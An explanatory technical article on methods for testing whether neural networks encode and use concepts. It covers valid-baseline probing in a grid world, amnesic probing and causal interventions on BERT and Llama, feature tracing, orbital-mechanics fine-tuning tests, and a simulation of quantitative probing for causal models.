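| Classifier | Real meanings (%) | Left and right swapped (%) | Meanings reassigned more widely (%) |
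|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer perceptron | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer perceptron | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All six scores were lower under the changed meanings. The two-layer perceptron had the highest scores and the smallest drops, as one would expect if a larger classifier can learn more of the task itself.

Training happened to provide a further check. About a fifth of the way through, the language model wrote the same program, nine "pick up" commands in a row, whatever the grids. Classifiers scored well at this stage because there was so little to learn. They scored equally well when left and right were swapped, so the comparison correctly attributed none of their accuracy to the language model.

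The last column of the table is less convincing than it looks because the wider reassignment may make the robot's direction harder to predict, regardless of what the language model has learned. Two of the five commands turn the robot in the real language. Under the wider reassignment four of them do, and none handles markers, so the robot's direction changes twice as often. Swapping left and right avoids this problem but produced much smaller drops. For a fair comparison, Jin and Rinard require that the alternative give commands only meanings that the language already has and leave the way commands combine unchanged. The wider reassignment meets both conditions, but they don't ensure that the new labels are as easy to predict as the real ones.

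### Three paths from the process to the score

Latent causal probing starts from a structural causal model, M, of how the training text was generated. In the grid world, M takes a starting grid and a list of commands, and computes each grid from the previous grid and the next command. The latent variables are the grids between the first and the last. The text omits them, but they help to predict it. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position, the last command is probably "move".

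The process M influences the classifier's accuracy along three paths:

```
           1. text -> language model -> representations --\
process M  2. labels for training the classifier ----------> accuracy
           3. labels for testing the classifier ----------/
```

To find out what the language model learned, a researcher needs to measure the contribution of path 1. The other two paths would exist even if the representations contained only a record of the text, because the researcher computes the labels directly from M.

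Causal inference has a standard way to isolate one path from a cause to its effect, which Jin and Rinard illustrate with umbrellas. Rain leads employees to bring umbrellas partly because they see the sky and partly because they hear the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% bring one on rainy days, but only 50% would on those same days if the forecast had been for sun. The path through the forecast then accounts for 30 percentage points. Jin and Rinard call this quantity the necessary indirect effect.

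To apply this to probing, write acc(A, B) for the expected accuracy when process A generated the language model's training text and process B supplied the labels for training and testing the classifier. For an alternative process M′, the effect of path 1 is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

The classifier's task is the same in both terms, so only the language model's training differs. The classifier's size and training are not on this path, but they affect how strongly the path's effect shows up in the score.

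Measuring acc(M′, M) requires training the language model again on text from a world with different rules. This is expensive for a large model, and impossible if nobody can produce that text.

### When a baseline is valid

Jin and Rinard's solution is to train one language model and two classifiers. Both classifiers use the same activations, the same split and the same architecture. One learns labels from M and the other learns labels from M′, which gives the difference

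d = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

This is a different quantity from the effect of path 1, because here the classifier's task changes and the language model stays the same. The two are connected only if M′ is suitable. Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline for M if

```
(1)  acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
(2)  acc(M, M′)  ≥ acc(M′, M)
```

The first inequality compares language models that learned from the process that supplied the labels, and the second compares models that learned from a different process. In both cases, the labels from M′ must be at least as easy to predict as the labels from M.

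Their Proposition 3.2 states that if M′ is a valid baseline and d is positive, then path 1 has a positive effect. This holds whether M is the real process and M′ the alternative or the other way round. The proof takes one line for each case:

```
acc(M, M)   − acc(M′, M)  ≥  acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)  =  d  >  0     by (2)
acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′)  ≥  acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)  =  d  >  0     by (1)
```

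The proof shows slightly more than the proposition states, because it makes d a lower bound on both effects. Suppose a classifier reaches 50% on the real labels and 35% on the alternative ones. By (2), if the language model had been trained on the alternative text, the classifier could have reached at most 35% on the real labels. At least 15 of the 50 percentage points therefore depend on what the language model learned from the real text.

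The guarantee no longer holds if the baseline is too hard. For example, suppose that in the alternative, every command sends the robot to a square given by a complicated formula, and that the language model keeps only a record of its text. A classifier might reach 50% on the real labels and 20% on the alternative ones, whichever text the language model was trained on. The difference d is 30 points, yet both effects are zero. Both inequalities fail because each would require 20 to be at least 50.

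Jin and Rinard did not train a second language model, so they did not measure acc(M′, M′) or acc(M′, M). They argue that the inequalities hold by symmetry. If the commands occur equally often and M′ only permutes their meanings, then M′ is the same process as M with the command names exchanged, and names should make no difference to training. The two sides of (1) are then equal, apart from chance variation between training runs.

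For (2), the argument is exact only when the permutation swaps commands in pairs. Suppose that "move" takes the meaning of "turn left", "turn left" that of "turn right", and "turn right" that of "move". Renaming the commands shows that acc(M′, M) equals the accuracy for the same cycle run backwards, which may be easier to read than the forward cycle. Averaging the results for a permutation and its reverse removes the problem. Because this model is small, a researcher could also train the second language model and measure the missing accuracies.

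### Bound and free latent values

The training text may not determine what the hidden grids contain. Jin and Rinard give the example of a program in which "put marker" comes just before "turn right". Under rival rules, "put marker" sends the robot to a random square, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down the marker and then turns it. The grid after the first command differs between the two sets of rules, but the final grid is the same, so a language model trained only on this example could not distinguish them.

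A latent value is free if two candidate processes that both generate the training data give it different values, and bound if all such processes give it the same value. This is identifiability applied to single values, so it also depends on the assumptions. For example, suppose a command works the same way at every step. A hidden grid is then bound if another training program starts from the same grid and stops after the same commands, because that program's printed final grid must match the hidden one.

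Splitting the labelled data in this way gives four measurements, depending on which part trains the classifier and which part tests it.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on bound values | Tested on free values |
|---|---|---|
| Bound values | Deductive knowledge | Inductive bias |
| Free values | Deductive bias | Inductive knowledge |

The two "knowledge" measurements use the same kind of value for training and testing, and show how much of it a classifier can extract. The two "bias" measurements show whether what the classifier learned carries over to the other kind. Inductive bias is probably the most interesting of the four. If a classifier trained only on cases where the text determines the answer also predicts the real values in the other cases, then the representations extend the known rules to new cases as the real process does.

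### The grid-world experiment

In their 2024 experiment, Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter language model on one million samples. The latent variables were the robot's position and direction, and the baseline permuted the meanings of the commands. The two-layer perceptron scored approximately as follows on the two knowledge measurements.

| Measurement | Real meanings (%) | Permuted meanings (%) | Difference d (points) |
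|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive knowledge | 51 | 36 | 15 |
| Inductive knowledge | 58 | 51 | 7 |

The differences suggest that the language model represents the free values less well, even though raw accuracy was higher for them (58% against 51%). On free values the classifier reached about 51% even for meanings that the language model had never encountered, so these values were evidently easier for the classifier to work out from whatever the activations held. A researcher who reported only raw accuracy would have attributed that ease to the language model.

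By the proposition, each difference is only a lower bound on the effect, so a larger difference need not mean a larger effect. But if the symmetry argument holds exactly, the differences equal the effects and we can compare them.

Both differences are positive, so by the proposition the language model learned something about the hidden grids, for both free and bound values. Jin and Rinard also found an inductive bias that generalised to new sequences of commands. That result is harder to attribute to retrieval because the language model could not have looked up the hidden grids in its training text.

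### Why a difference near zero settles nothing

Under this proposition, a positive difference is evidence that the language model represents the latent variables, but a zero or negative difference does not rule this out. Jin and Rinard showed this by swapping only left and right, which brought the difference close to zero for the same language model.

If nothing blocks the robot, swapping left and right reflects its path across the line of its initial heading. Even a linear classifier that can read the real position can easily produce the mirrored one by changing the sign of a coordinate. The swap satisfies both inequalities exactly, so it is a valid baseline, but it has almost no power to detect anything. In the 2023 study, the same swap lowered the classifiers' scores by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Those classifiers also had to predict whether the robot faced an obstacle, and obstacles stay where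 they are when the path is mirrored, which may explain the larger effect.

A good baseline has to be as easy as the real process but unrelated enough that knowing the state of one does not reveal the state of the other. It is sensible to check several permutations and report them all, because the largest of many differences will overstate the effect.

Many concepts have no alternative process to use. Jin and Rinard give part of speech as an example. To build M′, a researcher would have to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and that question may have no answer. Similarly, a researcher can permute the season labels on the photographs of the lawn, but that does not describe a world in which the seasons work differently and produce the same pictures.

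Programs are the natural place to extend the method, because they have exact rules and a computer can execute them again. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (July 2026) moves in this direction. It reports that linear classifiers can read latent representations of real-world programs from language models as they rewrite the code over many steps. A permuted baseline would be harder to justify for real code than for the grid world. Addition and subtraction do not occur equally often in real code, and a model trained on programming manuals has learned their meanings from more than the programs themselves. The symmetry argument would therefore fail, and the researcher would have to support the two inequalities in some other way.

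Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), presents the 2023 and 2024 techniques together, but later researchers do not seem to have adopted the valid-baseline test, and simpler controls remain in use. For example, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) compares its classifiers with chance and with an untrained network, and finds that they do much better than both on sentences in four languages. This comparison shows that training mattered, but not whether the language model inferred the structure or only stored information from which the classifier could infer it.

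*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) examines what models write instead of what they represent. It keeps programs identical but changes the formal rules given in the prompt. The models have to state which rule applies at each step and the value of every variable. As the title indicates, they relied more on what they had already learned about programming languages than on the rules in the prompt. This concerns whether a model can adopt new semantics, which is a separate question from whether it represents the old ones.

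### How much a positive difference shows

The claim that the language model learned something about the hidden grids is much weaker than the claim that it keeps track of the robot. Suppose the model stores a separate number for each command so far: +1 for a right turn, −1 for a left turn and 0 for anything else. A linear classifier can add these numbers to get the robot's net number of turns. If we permute the meanings so that the two marker commands turn the robot, both turns have the code 0, so the classifier can no longer tell right from left and its accuracy drops.

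The difference is positive and, consistent with the proposition, training on the real text caused it. The language model has learned that left and right turns are opposites, but it never computed the robot's direction. The classifier did that by adding up the turns. A positive difference rules out a record of the commands as arbitrary symbols, but not a record whose symbols already reflect some of their meaning.

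A language model that computes a state may compute only part of it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* points out that when several descriptions of the state can be decoded from the same representation, a classifier cannot show which of them the model relies on. Its alternative is to assign each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the whole model on a few labelled examples, and see how the model labels the rest. If the model organises its inputs by state, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same Othello board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

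A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on the first measure, where 1 is perfect, and the same architecture without that training scored 0.708. The trained version scored 0.624 on telling boards apart, and the untrained one scored 0.843. Training raised four other architectures' scores on the first measure but lowered their scores on the second, as it did for the transformer. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal. A language model in the grid world might similarly represent only as much of the hidden grid as it needs to predict the next command. A classifier trained to predict the robot's position would get partial credit for this, and the difference would be positive.

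A probe may also find a state that was already easy to read from the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose calling a representation of the world "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe can read it directly from the input. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of geography and of social categories, so finding a map of the world inside a language model does not show that the model built it. Li and colleagues suggest running the same classifier on the raw input or, if the input and the representation differ greatly in size, on a random function of the input.

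Permuting the commands deals with this problem in the grid world. A classifier can work out about as much for the permuted commands as for the raw ones, so that part of its accuracy cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Where no permutation is available, the raw-input comparison is the best substitute, although it cannot detect when a classifier learned the concept from inputs that the representation had preserved well.

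None of these comparisons involves the language model's output. Li and colleagues describe a network whose representation has two parts, one that contains a model of the world and another that the later layers use. Every test so far could succeed on the first part even if the network didn't use it.

A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language models on chess games and used linear classifiers to read the board from the last layer. They then played against each model, choosing the legal moves that made the classifier's board as wrong as possible. If the model used that board to choose its replies, these moves should have provoked illegal ones. For all 12 models trained on random games, they did so less often than random legal moves. One model trained on ten million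 games made an illegal reply in 54% of the games played this way and in 67% of those with random moves. The rate rose to 97% against an opponent that chose moves to maximise the model's own probability of an illegal reply, so the model could be led into errors far more often. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

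## Testing whether an encoded concept affects the output

Any network can encode information without using it, as most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models did. Later layers respond only to some directions in a representation, and the other directions can still carry information. An unused concept may be encoded because it correlates with something the network does use, or because an earlier layer already used it. In a transformer, each layer adds to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so information can stay in the list after the last layer that uses it.

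To test whether a network uses an encoded concept, researchers change that concept in the representation, hold the rest of the representation fixed and run the remaining layers. If h is the original representation, h′ the altered one and f the remaining layers, the effect on the output is f(h′) − f(h). For the network that predicts slippery lawns, we might change the encoded season of one photograph from dry to rainy and see whether the predicted probability of a slippery lawn rises. The hard part is producing an h′ that differs from h only in the season.

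### Removing the concept

The simplest change is to delete the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the following procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation.
2. Delete the direction the classifier relies on. For a single direction w, replace h with h − (w·h / w·w) w, which makes w·h zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and delete its direction too. Stop when a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common class.
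4. Run the rest of the network on the result and measure the change in the output.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions deleted instead.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Step 5 is needed because deleting any large set of directions damages a network. Only damage beyond what the random deletion causes is evidence that the network uses the concept.

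Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, BERT was right 94% of the time when the words were visible in the input.

| Concept | Classifier accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the concept (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
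| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In the first row, deleting grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but this meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and the control, which deleted as many random directions, did nearly as much damage. The evidence for parts of speech is much better. Classifiers found phrase boundaries easily, yet deleting them did not hurt word prediction, and this result made the method well known.

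That null result applies to one layer and one kind of input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers.

A null result can also mean that the deletion failed, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech (12 classes) from one of the first seven layers, the network recovered it from the remaining information, and classifiers on later layers could still predict it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

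Deletion can also remove too much. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned nearly to its original level or exceeded it for every concept except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that two newer methods are more targeted than INLP, which also makes random changes to the representation. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from recovering the concept.

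### Replacing the concept with another value

Instead of deleting the season, we can change it. One way is to take its value from another photograph. If v is a direction of length 1 that encodes the season, the new representation is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Suppose v·h is −1 for a dry-season photograph and 2 for a rainy-season one. Adding 3v to the first representation gives it the rainy-season value without changing its components at right angles to v. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, removing information shows whether it matters to the behaviour, while patching in a value shows whether the information is sufficient to produce it. Replacement also gives a more specific prediction, because a successful replacement should move the output towards what the network predicts for the rainy season, whereas damage to the network could move it anywhere.

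The result depends on how v was chosen. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave the language model Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded which decade it predicted. They then swapped the birth-year component between people and compared three ways of finding that component's direction. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights.

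| How they found the direction | Squared error in decoding the year (standardised) | Squared error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Optimising the swap itself | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The second error is also 13.7 without any swap, so swapping along the direction that decoded best had no effect. A researcher who tried only ordinary regression might have concluded that Llama does not use the birth year it encodes.

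The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the data, the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var its variance, λ the penalty and n the number of examples. Take two directions with invented numbers. The network uses the first, which has variance 4 and covariance 1. It ignores the second, which has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression (λ = 0) gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the fitted direction is almost entirely the useless one. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

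Emneby and colleagues measured decoding on Llama with the same 8,000 prompts they had used for fitting, which inflates the results of ordinary regression. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input, so overfitting to a sample cannot be the whole explanation. They recommend choosing the penalty that makes the intervention work best. Anyone who does this should measure the final effect on fresh data.

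### Scoring the intervention

An intervention can fail by leaving the concept partly in place or by disturbing other concepts. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failures. They train separate validation classifiers on data that played no part in building the intervention, and show them the representation before and after the change. The scores are

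```
completeness (replacement)  C = 1 − d(P_after, P_goal)
completeness (removal)      C = 1 − k/(k−1) · d(P_after, uniform)
side effects                S = 1 − d(Q_after, Q_before) / m
reliability                 R = 2CS / (C + S)
```

P is the validation classifier's probabilities for the k possible values of the target concept, and P_goal puts all the probability on the new value. Q is the probabilities for a concept that should not change. The distance d between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, and m is the largest possible distance from Q_before. An S of 1 means there are no side effects. Canby and colleagues call S "selectivity", but it is a different measure from the selectivity of classifiers on control tasks.

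Suppose we change a noun from singular to plural and the validation classifier now gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so C = 0.9. The probabilities for another noun's number also shift, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.7, so S = 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. Reliability, R, is the harmonic mean of C and S, which is 0.80. The harmonic mean is used so that an intervention that does nothing scores badly even though it has no side effects.

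Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the concept that should not change was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They trained the validation classifiers on sentences where the two were independent, because otherwise a classifier for one could have relied on the other.

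The comparison covers six methods. INLP and RLACE delete directions from the representation. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the representation across each classifier's decision boundary. The other three train a perceptron to predict whether the subject is singular or plural, then search for a small change to the representation that flips the prediction. These are the last-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength.

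| Method | Type | Completeness | Side effects (1 = none) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

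Each method has a strength setting, and turning it up generally made the change more complete and the side effects worse. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear replacements did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep, its accuracy fell almost to zero at most intervention strengths. This is the expected result if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb and now treats singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular.

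The low scores for removal are harder to interpret. INLP and AlterRep share their classifiers, so the gap between them must come from deleting information rather than replacing it. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so a validation classifier has never been trained on anything like the representation that removal is supposed to produce. Its confident predictions may reflect the classifier more than the information left in the representation. The side-effect score is also limited because it covers only concepts that have a trained validation classifier, and here only one did.

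### Side effects on other known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked at more concepts at once. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar let them control how strongly the concepts were correlated. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

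The concepts looked well separated by the usual decoding measures. Each linear classifier was accurate on the concept it was trained for and at chance on the rest. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Most features predicted only one concept, although a concept was typically spread over about ten features.

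They then steered the model towards each concept by taking the autoencoder feature that correlated best with it and setting that feature to five times its highest normal value. Classifiers on the last layer showed that the target concept changed as intended, but so did many others. The effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all the other concepts averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. The unintended effects together were therefore usually larger than the intended one, though each may have been smaller on its own.

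Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more), so the features hardly interfere with each other. Each feature affects several concepts at once.

Concepts should have been easiest to separate in a case this simple, with four concepts in machine-generated sentences. However, steering at five times the normal maximum is a strong intervention. If steering "season" in the lawn network changes the slipperiness prediction, we still have to check that it did not also change the encoded brightness or rain.

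### Tracing the features behind a classifier

When a classifier's direction affects the output, only part of the direction may be responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth classifier in Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the classifier, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

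Deleting features on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that only the classifier relied on changed the answer for 6%, and deleting random features for 1%. Ranking the features on one half of the data and deleting them on the other narrowed the gap, to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the classifier-only features. Most of the changes were from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true, so the shared features influence the answer without making it more accurate.

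Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the features back through the earlier layers. They replace the network's nonlinear blocks with transcoders, which reproduce each block's output as a sum of sparse features. They can then follow influence along linear paths from one feature to the next. Earlier work traced these paths to the next word, while they trace them to the scores of linear classifiers for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

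In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features that fed only the toxicity classifier cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Deleting the features that fed only the next-word prediction changed that word every time but lowered the classifier's score only to 101.8. Part of this contrast follows from the selection of features, which excluded any that fed both. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where deleting the classifier-only features changed the next word in 25% of cases in Gemma and barely changed the classifier's score in Llama-3.2-1B.

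The tracing is perhaps most useful for catching a classifier that has learned the wrong concept. The most informative feature behind the sentiment classifier was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably marks text as a film review. One feature behind the truthfulness classifier responds to place names, which is unsurprising because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. In the reasoning data, a feature for phrases like "formal or casual" appeared with 71 reasoning prompts and no memory prompts, because the reasoning questions often asked for a comparison.

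Palit and colleagues state several limits of their method. It cannot detect anything the transcoder leaves out or merges. A classifier trained on correlated labels may still be detecting style. Their count of which features are present ignores how active each one is, so it would miss a concept encoded in activation strength.

### The orbital-mechanics test

Interventions do not change the network's weights. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* instead uses a fine-tuning test, applied to both planetary orbits and Othello boards.

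The orbit network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets go next. It did so with an R² above 0.9999, including for systems it had not seen. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The test of whether the network relies on this state had four steps:

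1. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state as the quantity to predict.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Ask every copy for predictions on the same new orbits, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions.
4. Compare the result with that of a model that receives the true state as its input.

The network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

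A second experiment used Newton's law directly. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which omits the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model given the true state, so the task was feasible.

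Decoding could not have shown this, because a regressor trained to read the force from a representation may succeed even if the network never groups orbits by their state. Here the network has to fill in the cases between a few examples, and its predictions show which orbits it treats as alike. The first test also does not depend on how the researcher describes the state, a choice that greatly affected the results of the Othello classifiers.

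Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test measures how the network learns and only indirectly how it predicted orbits. A network can also score poorly even if training taught it something useful. Training on Othello moves lowered the transformer's score for telling boards apart, but the trained transformer learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one.

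*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input format. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. A linear regressor recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates. When the network received only the last two positions, regressors recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, they recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9.

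This suggests that the first network calculates forces and the second fits ellipses, as Kepler did. But the evidence comes from decoding each quantity at the layer where it decodes best. A researcher who had probed the ellipse-fitting network only for force would have found an R² of 0.9 and might well have concluded that the network used Newtonian mechanics.

### Reading the four combinations

Decoding and intervention can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible results.

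| | Changing the concept changes the output | The output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | The network probably uses the concept | The concept is unused here, or the intervention missed it |
| **Not decodable** | The classifier cannot read the form the network uses, or the intervention damaged something else | No evidence that the concept is here |

If both succeed, side effects could still explain the result. The effect should be larger than that of changes along random directions, match what we would expect from the concept's new value, and not come from changes in the other concepts most likely to have shifted.

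A classifier can often decode a concept from a model's representations even though changing the encoded concept does not affect the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models in which classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the same intervention had no reliable effect, and changing 16 directions had no more effect than the control. Before concluding that a model like BAGEL does not use the concept, a researcher should try a regularised classifier, a nonlinear intervention and other layers.

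*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes a single score for this case, which is decoding accuracy above chance minus the intervention's effect, both scaled from 0 to 1. A large positive score means that the concept can be decoded but intervening on it has little effect on the output. Reporting the two numbers separately is better, because the score is zero whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.1.

In the third case, a concept affects the output even though a classifier cannot decode it. Elazar and colleagues say that a network cannot use information on which a classifier scores at chance, but this holds only if the classifier can use all the information that the later layers can use. That condition was not met for Huang and Chang's middle-layer tokens. They copied whole tokens, which requires no classifier and so can reveal a concept that decoding misses. Because this also copies everything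 else in the token, the two images should differ only in the concept.

When neither test detects an effect, the conclusion depends on whether they could have detected one. The simplest way to find out is to run them on a concept the network must be using, such as the subject's grammatical number when BERT predicts a verb's form. If they detect no effect there either, their results on the new concept are uninformative.

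## How often a causal model passes and is still wrong

A causal model can reproduce every known effect and still be wrong about the target effect. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know the target effect too, which in practice means using simulated data. Grünbaum and colleagues ran such a simulation when they introduced quantitative probing, which tests a causal model by checking how many known effects it reproduces. No later study seems to have repeated it, so almost all the evidence on the method's error rate comes from this one experiment.

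### The simulation

Each run began with a random causal graph of seven yes-or-no variables. Every possible arrow had a 10% chance of being included, and the researchers redrew any graph that contained a cycle. For each combination of values of a variable's direct causes, they drew its probability of "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1. They generated 1,000 samples and calculated the true effects from the known probabilities.

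The analysis started with the samples and 30% of the true arrows, rounded down. A search algorithm proposed the rest of the graph, and linear regression estimated the effects. The target was a randomly chosen effect with a directed path from treatment to outcome. Another 24 of the 49 treatment-outcome pairs were quantitative probes. An estimate counted as a hit if it was within a tolerance of 0.1 of the true value, and the hit rate is the share of probes that were hits.

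Of the 2,200 runs, 814 stopped because of modelling problems that a person would have had to fix, leaving 1,386. Almost all of these had a hit rate of at least 0.8. A plot of the individual runs showed no visible relationship between the hit rate and the error in the target effect. But when Grünbaum and colleagues averaged the runs at each hit rate, the mean error and the mean number of wrong arrows both fell as the hit rate rose.

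Fifteen of the 1,386 runs (1.1%) had a perfect hit rate and a target error of at least 0.2. But someone whose model has just passed every probe needs to know the share among runs with a perfect hit rate, which must be higher because some of the 1,386 runs missed a probe.

Many of the graphs had two or more unconnected parts. Among the 656 runs with a connected graph, four (0.6%) had both a perfect hit rate and a large error, compared with 11 (1.5%) of the 730 runs with a disconnected graph.

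### Three models that passed every probe

In one of the 15 runs, the target was the effect of x3 on x5. The true value was 0.5 and the estimate was 0. The algorithm's only mistake was reversing the arrow between these two variables. They were in a separate part of the graph, so the mistake did not affect the probes elsewhere. The direction could not have been determined from the data either, because both versions of the graph imply the same independences. Probing the effect of x5 on x3 would probably have exposed the error, since the true effect is zero and the reversed arrow implies a nonzero one.

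In another run, the target was the effect of x5 on x6, which the model estimated as 0 instead of 0.28. The algorithm had again reversed the arrow between treatment and outcome, and had also missed an arrow from x5 to x2. This time the treatment had a known cause:

```
True graph:        x3 -> x5 -> x6
Discovered graph:  x3 -> x5 <- x6
```

The discovered graph has no path from x3 to x6, so it predicts that x3 has no effect on x6. Grünbaum and colleagues point out that this effect could have exposed the error but was not among the 24 probes. Even if it had been, the graph might still have passed. The effect runs through x5, so it is roughly the effect of x3 on x5 multiplied by 0.28. It would exceed the tolerance of 0.1 only if the effect of x3 on x5 were more than about 0.36.

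The last example that Grünbaum and colleagues examine did include a suitable probe, the effect of x4 on x2. The target was the effect of x1 on x2, which was estimated at 0 when the true value was −0.24. The discovered graph also had no path from x4 to x2, so its estimate for the probe was 0, when the true value was 0.07. This error went undetected because the tolerance of 0.1 accepted anything from −0.03 to 0.17.

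Effects this small must have been common in the simulation. If a variable has one direct cause, the effect is the difference between two numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the probability that it lies within 0.1 of zero is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. An effect that passes through one intermediate variable is the product of two such differences, which lies within 0.1 of zero with probability of about 0.62. A model could therefore miss most two-step effects entirely and still pass the probes for them. Narrower tolerances would help, but only down to the sampling error, which is about 0.03 for a comparison of two groups of 500.

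### What the simulation leaves open

A model can reach a hit rate of 0.8 without finding any real effects, because the graphs had few arrows. Most variables had no effect on each other, and a model passes those probes as long as it doesn't include a false path. Suppose that six of the 42 pairs of distinct variables have a directed path from treatment to outcome, and that one of the six is the target. A random set of 24 probes from the remaining 41 pairs contains about three with a real effect. A model with no arrows would pass the other 21, for a hit rate of 88%, but would estimate the target effect as 0. Analysts should report the hit rate separately for zero and nonzero effects, or compare it with that of an empty graph.

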